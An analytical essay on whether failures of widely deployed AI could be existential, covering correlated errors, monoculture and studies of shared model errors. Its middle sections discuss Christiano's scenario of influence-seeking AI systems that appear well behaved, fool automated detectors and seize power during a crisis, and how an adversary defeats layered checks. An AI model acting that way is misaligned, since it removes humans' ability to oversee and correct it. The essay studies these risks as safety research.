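# Could failures of widely deployed AI be existential, or would society recover?

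## What counts as a breadth-driven failure, and what would make one existential?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a loss from which humanity never recovers. Most writing on the subject concerns very capable systems. It usually describes someone building a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything and losing control of it, with civilisation ending soon afterwards. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller AI-related harms build up and weaken economies and governments until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse.

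Some of these smaller harms arise because people use ordinary AI systems in so many places. Sceptics doubt that such harms could ever be existential, because they involve no adversarial optimizer, an agent that searches for ways to cause harm and adapts to defeat attempts to stop it. Without one, they argue, people can notice the failure, patch it and recover. The strength of this argument depends on evidence and on what counts as a failure, as recovery and as existential.

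### Capability and breadth

A breadth-driven failure is harm that grows large because AI systems are used in many places, not because one system is exceptionally capable. Such harm can grow as more people come to rely on a system, even if the system itself doesn't change. Harm can also grow because a system becomes able to do more damage. For example, a model that can help design a pathogen is more dangerous than one that cannot, even if only one person has it.

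Most real cases involve both capability and breadth, since capability roughly determines how much harm one use can do and breadth determines how many uses there are. A rough test is to imagine that only one copy of the system existed. If the harm would nearly vanish, breadth was driving it. By that test, an attack by one person who uses a freely downloadable model to make a working pathogen is not breadth-driven, however ordinary the model is, because one copy would be enough.

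In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares this kind of failure to a financial crisis. Banks lend to one another, each holds a little less cash than before, and eventually some trigger exposes the weaknesses they share, without any single powerful bank manipulating the world economy. She thinks AI could create the same pattern if organisations deploy it pervasively, in connected systems, without suitable safeguards. Kasirzadeh describes many different harms, from disinformation to surveillance, building up over time, but breadth-driven failures can also be fast. A flaw in one widely copied model could cause failures everywhere within an afternoon.

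That last case is a correlated error, in which many systems make the same mistake together more often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 warehouses each use an AI system to place orders, and each system has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. That averages one serious mistake a day, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the systems fail independently, more than five warehouses go wrong on the same day only about six days in 10,000. If they all run one model with one flaw, all 1,000 go wrong together on one day in 1,000, and none do on the other days. Testing a single warehouse would show the same reliability in both cases. The second case does much more damage, because neighbouring warehouses can cover for an empty one only if they have stock themselves. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes,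 and we would have to measure them to find out where.

The other kind of breadth-driven failure is mass misuse, the harmful use of available AI tools by many people who do not coordinate. If 100 million people have a tool and one in 10,000 uses it for fraud, there are 10,000 fraudsters. Each may do little harm, but the total rises with the number of users even if the tool never improves.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI risks along seven dimensions, two of which separate correlated error from mass misuse fairly cleanly. Intent distinguishes accidents from misuse, and competence distinguishes a model failing at something people want from one succeeding at something they do not want. Correlated error is an accident and a failure, since the warehouses wanted sound orders and did not get them. Mass misuse is deliberate, and the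 model does what the fraudster wants. A patch that makes a model more reliable therefore helps with correlated error but does nothing about mass misuse, and might make it worse. Misusers also have aims of their own, so it is less obvious in their case that no opponent is behind the harm.

### What "non-frontier" means now

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a non-frontier system is built on a weaker or older model. Both terms therefore depend on the date.

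This is easiest to see in open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and no one can withdraw it. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based the estimate on its Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability, on which the average gap was 8 points. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6 on that index, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150.0. Their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the two can only be called about level, but that still means anyone with the hardware could download a model in April 2026 that was roughly as capable as a leading commercial product from eight months earlier.

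Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag the frontier by four months may be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its writers call the data imperfect. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearer eight months. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. It also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

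All of these figures are under a year, so today's ordinary system was recently a leading one. An argument that ordinary AI is too weak to do serious harm therefore soon goes out of date. If a frontier model worried people last year, a model about as capable is probably now available to anyone who wants it. Old models also remain available because their developers cannot recall them, and a flaw in one can persist after its developer has lost interest in fixing it.

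The standard American measure of AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the newest results, tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 25.0% of US employer businesses reported using AI in some business function in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Adoption has run slightly ahead of firms' plans. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months.

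On October 19, 2026, the Census Bureau began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, in response to an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first results after the change, the share of "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The last figure under the old wording, 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, is probably safer to quote than the newest one. The Bureau made a larger change in November 2025, when it stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after that date do not form a single trend.

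Other surveys give very different levels of AI use. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52% of those with 250 or more, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

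AI use is wide but still light. These headline figures show that it is spreading, but they don't distinguish a firm where AI drafts emails from one where it dispatches lorries, or count how many firms run the same model. So they don't show that many essential services already depend on one system, which the more alarming breadth-driven failures require.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three forms by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), humans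 without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation in a terrible state that it cannot leave (unrecoverable dystopia).

These definitions depend mostly on permanence. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens, for instance, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset of those. In *Existential risks* (2002), Bostrom similarly requires an existential risk to be both global and terminal. In his scheme, a genocide that annihilates a people is terminal for them but local, a classification that doesn't measure how much they suffered.

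Some of the largest disasters in history were not existential, because the societies they struck eventually recovered. After the western half of the Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, cities shrank, long-distance trade contracted and literacy declined for centuries in much of western Europe. The eastern half survived for nearly another thousand years, and the west in time regained what it had lost and went far beyond it. The Black Death killed, by common estimates, between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years around 1350, and the population took perhaps two centuries to return to its earlier level. But neither disaster was worldwide. People elsewhere still had the skills, goods and books that the stricken places had lost, so these recoveries are weaker evidence about a breakdown that reaches every country at once.

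Ord defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum, which might seem to rule out most breadth-driven failures. Kasirzadeh objects that this leaves out gradual causes. But her accumulative story also ends with a triggering event and an irreversible collapse, so her dispute with Ord is about how the world gets to that point. The decisive moment is harder to identify in a scenario described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which humans gradually lose control. For breadth-driven failures, the end state seems the better test. A permanent and drastic loss is existential, however long it takes to happen.

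This sets a high bar. A failure could kill hundreds of millions of people and still be recoverable if humanity could eventually regain what it had lost, even over centuries. A sceptic can therefore be right that breadth-driven failures are not existential even if one of them turns out to be the worst event in history.

### Noticing, correcting and rebuilding

Recovery sounds like one thing, but it has three steps, and a society can fail at any of them.

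People first have to notice that something is wrong. This is easy when a screen goes dark. It is much harder when a system gives plausible but bad answers, or when each victim sees only a small private loss. Growing weakness can also go unnoticed because the system compensates for it, as with Vredenburgh's banks. Until reserves fell below a tipping point, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures that might have prompted regulators to act.

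The next step is correction, which covers everything people do to stop a failure after it starts. Noticing is strictly the first part of correction, but the two go wrong for different reasons. Once someone has noticed a failure, others must find the cause and then patch the system or switch it off. If the model runs on one company's servers, a single decision may be enough. The publisher of an open-weight model can issue a repaired version but cannot change the copies already in use, so every operator has to learn of the fault and act on it while the damage continues.

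Rebuilding starts when the failure has stopped but its effects remain. It requires institutional capacity, meaning the trained people, organisations, records and authority that a society needs to run and repair its systems. A country may correct a fault in a week and still lack the engineers to restart the systems it broke.

The steps apply differently to Ord's three forms of existential catastrophe. Extinction would require the damage to reach everybody before people corrected the failure. A collapse would be unrecoverable if the survivors could never rebuild. A permanent bad state could arise without a dramatic breakdown if people never noticed what was wrong or those who noticed had no power to change it.

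### The shared-fault example

To illustrate these steps, suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that is good at routine planning and cheap to run. Over several years, software firms in about forty countries build it into their products. Supermarkets and wholesalers use it to decide how much food to order and where to send their lorries, grid operators use it to schedule power stations, and banks use it to decide which payments to hold for a check. The model falls well behind the frontier, but it works, so nobody replaces it. The products have different brand names, and most operators do not know that they share a model.

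One morning, the market and weather data that all these products use contains an odd run of values, unlike anything in the model's training. Every copy treats the values as a sign that demand has collapsed. Warehouses cut their orders, power stations stay idle, and payment systems hold back transfers that look out of place in a slump. The copies make the same mistake without any attack or communication between them, because they are all the same model.

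The errors then set off a cascade, in which the failure of one part overloads or disables others, which fail in turn. Cold stores lose power, unpaid suppliers stop shipping, and some of the engineers who could repair the grid software cannot pay for fuel to get to work.

The outcome depends on several details that the example leaves open: how long it takes anyone to see that three industries have the same fault, whether staff can still order food and schedule power by hand, and how many countries run a different system and can send help. The adoption surveys give no reason to think that any model holds such a position today. The example assumes that one does because the sceptics' reply should apply best to a failure with no opponent, a single cause and an obvious off switch.

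## Why might the lack of an adversary make recovery likely?

In the shared-fault example, nobody wants the warehouses to stay empty. The supermarkets, the grid operators and the banks all want the fault gone, as does the company that published the model, and the model does nothing to stop them removing it. The sceptics' reply starts from this fact. Written out step by step, it runs:

1. When widely used AI systems fail by accident, nothing works against repair.
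2. So the failures stay visible, because nothing hides them.
3. So people patch them before the damage adds up.
4. So society recovers.

The lack of an adversary can't guarantee recovery, because the later steps of noticing, correction and rebuilding can each go wrong without one. The reply makes more sense as a claim that people repair accidental failures far more often than failures that an adversary works to prolong. Some simple arithmetic supports that claim.

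### What an adversary adds

Suppose a grid operator puts every schedule from its planning software through three checks, and each check misses 1% of faulty schedules. If the checks miss faults independently, a random fault gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the software produced 1,000 faulty schedules a year, the operator would act on one about once in a thousand years.

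An adversary can search for a fault that gets past all three checks, so it needs only one to exist. If ten million faults are possible, about ten will get past all three, and the chance that none will is about one in 22,000. An adversary with its own copy of the checks, trying 1,000 faults a minute, would find one in about 17 hours on average. It would need only about 300 tries, 100 per check, if it could see which check caught a fault and alter the fault to beat that check without losing its gains against the others.

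An adversary that finds a fault can use it against every operator that has the same checks. When someone closes that gap, the adversary learns to stop looking there and moves on to another. Random faults don't adapt in this way, so a patch against an accident permanently removes part of the problem.

Accidents are somewhat more dangerous than this suggests, partly because AI is so widely deployed. Suppose AI systems around the world make a billion decisions a day and one in 10,000 is faulty. That gives 100,000 faults a day. If each fault faces three independent checks that each miss one in 100, one fault gets past all three about every ten days. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that the faults that get through are scattered, and that people deal with each one before the next arrives.

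The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the checks fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, question the same assumption in AI safety research, where developers who accept that no single technique guarantees safety increasingly layer several. Layers that fail under the same conditions add little protection. Suppose one fault in 1,000 is of a kind that all three of the grid operator's checks miss. Even without an adversary, about one fault in 1,000 then gets through, a thousand times as many as if the checks failed independently, although each check still misses only 1% of faults when tested separately.

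An adversary can get past the checks meant to prevent a failure and then interfere with the clean-up. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread or to escape the clean-up crews, and it certainly isn't outthinking them. A power-seeking AI would be trying to defeat people's efforts to stop it. A crew that fences off contaminated ground can expect the fence to be just as useful the next day, without having to plan for an opponent's response.

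Carlsmith drew this contrast to explain why power-seeking AI is unusually dangerous, not to argue that accidents are always recoverable. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. A sceptic can fairly use the same contrast to argue that AI accidents are like contamination, which does not resist clean-up. That lack of resistance made it possible to contain the Chernobyl accident, but it did not make the clean-up quick or complete. Forty years after the reactor exploded, Ukraine still keeps people from living in most of the zone around it.

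### Christiano's whimper and bang

Much of the argument about AI catastrophe without a single dominant machine goes back to Paul Christiano's short essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which he wrote to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He describes two problems that he expects to interact, and that he considers the most important if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want.

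Part I is about measurement. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure over short periods, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works. For example, testing messages on Bob can show which ones persuade him to vote for Alice, but helping him work out whether he should vote for her also requires understanding what would be good for him. Christiano gives several such pairs, including reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and he thinks machine learning will widen the gap.

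He expects society to rely more and more on measurable proxies that drift away from what people want. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislation would be optimised to look as though it solves problems.

Christiano accepts that for a while people will notice this and fix it by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. This is the recovery sceptics expect, but he thinks it eventually stops working. As the system grows more complex, fixing it becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that over to trial and error as well, again with some easily measured target. By then, millions of systems that each pursue a simple goal together resist any large repair. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Many people sense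 that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and well-informed people disagree about whether the situation is bad at all. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Humans slowly lose any real ability to steer society, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

Part II, "going out with a bang", is about systems that expand their own influence, as organisms and growth-obsessed companies do. Training searches over a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence would score well, because doing the task properly is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries that many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training changes policies gradually, so a system might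 learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

If AI systems did seek influence, that behavior would be hard to remove. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved rewards the appearance of good behavior. Detecting influence-seekers requires some advantage in knowledge over them, and if people automate the detection, the detectors come under the same pressure to seem well behaved.

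In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless early on. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes money and disappears. Christiano argues against sceptics that fixing small failures well may prevent the medium-sized failure that would have warned people of the larger danger. He also thinks society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, these systems gain more from holding power after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate, so they stop behaving as intended. He expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, the disturbance pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, and frightened people make it worse.

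At first this would look much like any other breakdown of a complex system. Christiano thinks the difference comes afterward, when powerful influence-seeking systems remain and people probably can't get rid of them. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order that is ignored.

Readers disagreed about how violent the essay's scenario was meant to be. In the comments, Carl Shulman complained that the wording led people to think no robot armies were involved. Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence, and that influence-seeking systems would eventually be in conflict with humans. He also said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes failure without predicting it.

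Shulman doubted that the slow decline of Part I could last. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the harm, such as the manipulation from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they can no longer undo it, the decline will continue to a near-total loss of control. This amounts to the sceptics' reply, on the condition that people can still undo the harm.

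Christiano's later remarks suggest why the condition might fail. In an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By that point, he said, people have created a collective system much more powerful than humans, they have no other options, and the system could clearly stop them. This could be true even if no single AI employee were powerful.

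### The case that things only break

In February 2024, otto.barten published a rebuttal, *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk (and alignment is not the solution)*, on the forum LessWrong. He had already argued for an AI pause, and he thinks takeover by a very capable system is the most likely existential risk. But he put the chance that Christiano's two scenarios, taken together, would lead to an existential event at less than 0.1%.

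His main claim is that in both scenarios things are "breaking" and nobody is "taking". He thinks random failures that push in different directions are very unlikely to kill everyone. Some peoples in the Amazon and on remote islands have almost no contact with the rest of the world and would not need the systems that broke. Billions of other people make little use of AI, and farming and transport have fallback systems, which he would like governments to expand. He also considers an unrecoverable collapse extremely unlikely. He argues that a permanent dystopia would need somebody to coordinate it and keep its systems working, which many failing AIs could not do.

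He supports this with four claims about the AIs. First, none of them could take over alone. If many could, he reasons, the first slight conflict of interest would already have set off a successful attempt, so each AI in Christiano's world must fall well short of that. Second, he expects each AI to run only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%. Third, their goals would differ, since one might work for an American advertising company and another for the Chinese military, and they would cooperate only where it suited them both. Fourth, organisations would deploy them years apart, so people could learn from the early failures, sue the companies responsible and regulate later ones.

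These claims are reasonable for AIs with separate goals and separate designs, but they don't fit the shared-fault example, where the copies fail together without having to agree on anything. Installing the copies in different years doesn't help much, because the fault hadn't appeared in any earlier year. There, the sceptic has to rely on the simpler point that nothing resists the repair.

### What the commenters answered

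Several commenters objected that a species can die out without anyone trying to destroy it. One wrote that a much more powerful species, pursuing something else nearby, usually changes the environment until the weaker one can't survive. Another pointed out that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without any master plan. He put the chance of human extinction in Christiano's scenario at around 90%, because he thought powerful optimizers that change the world a lot and don't care about people will generally kill them. otto.barten agreed that most extinctions have been side effects, but noted that humans deliberately eradicated smallpox. He thought deliberate conflict became more likely the closer AIs' power was to humans' ability to resist.

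He also relied on public pressure, arguing that if a company run by an AI used too much oxygen, there would be an outcry, lawsuits and plenty of time to regulate. The commenter who had described extinction as a side effect replied that this works only early on, before people lose control of the media and government. After that, the commenter said, the AIs would settle questions such as oxygen use among themselves, and human protests would matter only to the extent that some AI cared about them.

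In a related exchange, one commenter argued that society notices the damage from political polarisation driven by social media algorithms, automated spam and declining search results, but does little that works. otto.barten replied that people tolerate these harms because they don't threaten human survival and because, on balance, people want social media. He argued that people can act when they decide to, citing the Dutch ban on smartphones during secondary school lessons. That example shows a ban is possible when the harm is clear, the ban causes little disruption and a school can enforce it, but it is weak evidence that a country could restrict a technology its economy depends on.

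One commenter expected AIs to cooperate at least as well as humans do, since cooperation brings gains from trade and training tends to reward it. Wei Dai had gone further in a 2019 comment under Christiano's post, suggesting that AIs might avoid the difficulties humans face in working together because they could merge their goals or become copies of one another. otto.barten accepted that AIs would cooperate where it served them, but he expected other AIs, as well as people, to resist a group that tried to disempower humans. He treated a deliberate takeover by many AIs acting together as a separate danger, and a larger one than Christiano's scenarios.

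He later partly changed his mind. He came to think that Christiano, or at least most of his readers, had in mind AIs that were already superhuman and held powerful positions, such as heads of companies and even states. He agreed that these AIs could cause human extinction if they all worked together. He still thought this unlikely, because a journalist AI would expose a company AI that harmed people, and because deployment would be gradual enough for governments to regulate by trial and error. He also cited his own group's survey work, which found that about 19% of the public was already aware of existential risk from AI, and he expected awareness to become nearly universal before the danger arrived. But he was now less confident about giving an upper bound, so the 0.1% figure is best read as his initial view.

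Much of this dispute came from the two sides having different systems in mind. otto.barten was estimating the chance that many fairly weak AIs would break by accident and end civilisation, while the commenter who said 90% was estimating what happens once powerful optimizers run the world, so they could both be right. Another commenter pointed out that Part II describes an intentional takeover, and Christiano distinguishes it from a normal accident because influence-seeking systems remain afterwards. An argument about AIs that break by accident therefore doesn't apply to Part II.

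This argument doesn't quite apply to Part I either, because the AIs there are not breaking. Each does very well at the target people gave it. People lose control because many systems work as designed and nobody can change the design, which also weakens the argument that a dystopia would need coordination. If that loss of control were permanent and drastic, it would be an unrecoverable dystopia in Toby Ord's sense.

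The critics' replies mostly assume that AIs will already hold most of the real power by the time trouble comes, so they largely don't address otto.barten's main point, which was that people would see the trouble coming and ban the dangerous uses first. Whether people would do that depends on politics and the speed of change. The analogy with chimpanzees doesn't help answer this, because chimpanzees never had the chance to regulate humans.

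### Which failures the reply covers

It helps to ask, for any particular failure, what the AI systems are optimising for and whether repair would get in the way.

In the shared-fault example, the model does not act to preserve the fault, so an engineer who switches a warehouse back to manual ordering meets no resistance from the software. The sceptics' reply fits this case well, though its first step is slightly too strong even here, because a software company that fears lawsuits may deny that its product is to blame, and an operator may delay reporting a fault to protect its reputation. Regulators have long experience with this kind of obstruction, and those who obstruct usually want service restored too.

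The lack of an adversary is less reassuring when many systems each optimise for something, even without coordinating. Suppose a police force uses software that tries 1,000 tactics and ranks them by how far reported crime falls. Ten tactics prevent crime and cut reports by 5%. Ten others make it harder to file a report and cut reports by 20%. The software recommends making reports harder to file. Following that recommendation removes the evidence that would have alerted people, even though the software has no aim of deceiving anyone. If a reformer then makes reporting easy again, reported crime rises and the software scores the reform as a failure.

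The first two steps of the reply can therefore fail without an adversary, because selection for a bad measure is enough to hide a failure and penalise its repair. People can still check the police figures by surveying a sample of households about crimes they suffered, reported or not. That works as long as somebody outside the system runs the survey and has the authority to act on it, which is Shulman's condition again. So the reply applies to cases with many uncoordinated optimizers only while people keep independent ways of checking and the power to overrule the software's recommendations.

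The argument that society would probably recover because it faces no adversary doesn't apply to a single adversarial optimizer, such as Carlsmith's power-seeking AI. Christiano's influence-seekers are harder to classify. There are many of them and they have no common plan, but each would adapt to defeat attempts to remove it. They might not need a plan, because their incentives would all change at once if society became too fragile to recover. One reader of Christiano's 2019 essay doubted this, arguing that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police each other. If that is right, the scenario in Part II of the essay is much less dangerous than it looks, and otto.barten's balance of power could hold. Whether it is right depends on how such systems would behave in a situation that nobody has observed.

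Part II also requires systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach a goal, so its danger comes from how capable the systems are as well as how widely they are deployed. Ordinary AI will have these capabilities before long, because models that anyone can download quickly gain the abilities of frontier models.

A system can also move from one case to another without anyone intending it. The planning model in the shared-fault example has open weights, so any software firm can retrain its copy. Suppose one firm retrains the model by rewarding it for high stock levels in the warehouses' reports. A model that used to make honest mistakes would then earn more reward whenever its mistakes didn't show up in those reports, and the publisher would have no way of knowing.

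## Do widely deployed AI systems fail together?

In the shared-fault example, every product fails because they all run the same model. Spreading the work across models from different companies could keep some products running when one model fails. The sceptics' reply depends on a similar kind of backup, because recovery is much easier when a neighbouring country or a rival supplier still has working systems. But this only helps if different models fail separately, and researchers who tested this in several ways found that models from different companies share far more errors than chance would produce.

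### Why operators converge on one model

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to a single disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies the equivalent in decision-making, where many organisations rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms. The recruiters make errors independently of each other. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

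If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own recruiter instead, it would often get the recruiter's first choice. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's assumptions, a first choice is better on average than a second choice from an equally accurate list, so the algorithm must be accurate enough to make up for the loss of an independent choice. They prove that there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people if neither adopted it. This is because, when both adopt it, each firm faces a rival that is better at identifying and hiring good candidates. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms are better off using it.

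Others doubt that the harm is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that every decision-maker shuts out the same people. These are reasonable replies about everyday decisions, but a breadth-driven failure is a rare event. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is most useful here for the incentive it describes. Each firm has good reasons to choose the shared algorithm, and no firm counts the benefit to others of choosing a different one. So we can't assume that markets will keep spare models running in case the popular one fails.

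### Why different models make the same mistakes

Competing companies still build their models in similar ways. They train on large parts of the same public internet, adjust the result using human feedback that probably rewards similar habits, and nearly all use the transformer design. Some products also descend from the same base model. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that switching vendors changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model, but the old and new models usually share much of their training data.

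Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most right answers, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the pair chose the same wrong option. On Helm, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

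Having the same company or base architecture explains only a little of this. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models agreed about seven percentage points more often when they came from the same company, and about eight points more often when they had the same base architecture. A typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time.

People taking the same test would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong options look right to nearly everyone. The 60% figure suggests that a second model is a poor check on the first, but it doesn't show that models are worse at checking each other than the people they replace.

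Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 ranked applicants at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. If they all used the same model, three-quarters would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about a fifth got none. Some of those applicants may have been rejected because they were unsuitable, but applicants still had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

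Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared models with people more directly. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes the forecasting site Metaculus had already recorded. A model that gives 70% has an error of +0.7 if the event doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Some models had probably picked up the outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three were both extremely confident and right. Leaving those out raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

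Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Also, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. Some of the models' 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the events were to predict, and the true gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

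### Whether voting helps

Software engineers have worried about correlated error for decades, because one way to make a critical program reliable is to have several teams write it separately and take a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers each write the same missile-interception program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than if their failures had been independent.

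Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake. They should have calculated the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs written by different companies' AI systems often failed on exactly the same inputs.

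Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes particular to one program and left the ones that many programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems and got a less encouraging result. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

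They also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. The odd run of market and weather data in the shared-fault example is also an edge case. No mixed group of models beat the strongest single model, so an operator who wants the most reliable system on an ordinary day may do best to buy the same model as everyone else.

Studies disagree about whether AI models' errors are becoming more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in code, because weak models shared crude errors that strong ones avoided, such as writing programs too slow for large inputs. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the increase in shared errors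 if some answer keys are mistaken, since accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. The evidence that models share errors is much stronger than the evidence on whether the sharing is growing.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

A small amount of sharing can matter a lot. If ten of the operators in the shared-fault example each had a serious failure on one day in 1,000, and their failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing on a given day would be (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. In practice this would never happen.

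Now suppose that a tenth of each operator's failures come from a cause that hits all ten at once, and that the rest remain independent. The shared cause strikes on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

| Share of failures with a common cause | How often all ten fail on the same day |
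|---|---|
| None | Once in about 3 × 10²⁷ years |
| 1% | Once in about 270 years |
| 10% | Once in about 27 years |
| 50% | Once in about 5.5 years |
| All | Once in about 2.7 years |

As with the 1,000 warehouses, each operator's own records look the same in every row. If a tenth of failures were shared, an operator would have about ten failures in 27 years, only one of them shared. It would have no reason to treat that one differently until it learned that the other operators had failed too.

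More operators wouldn't help. With 100 instead of ten, the shared cause would still strike about once in 27 years.

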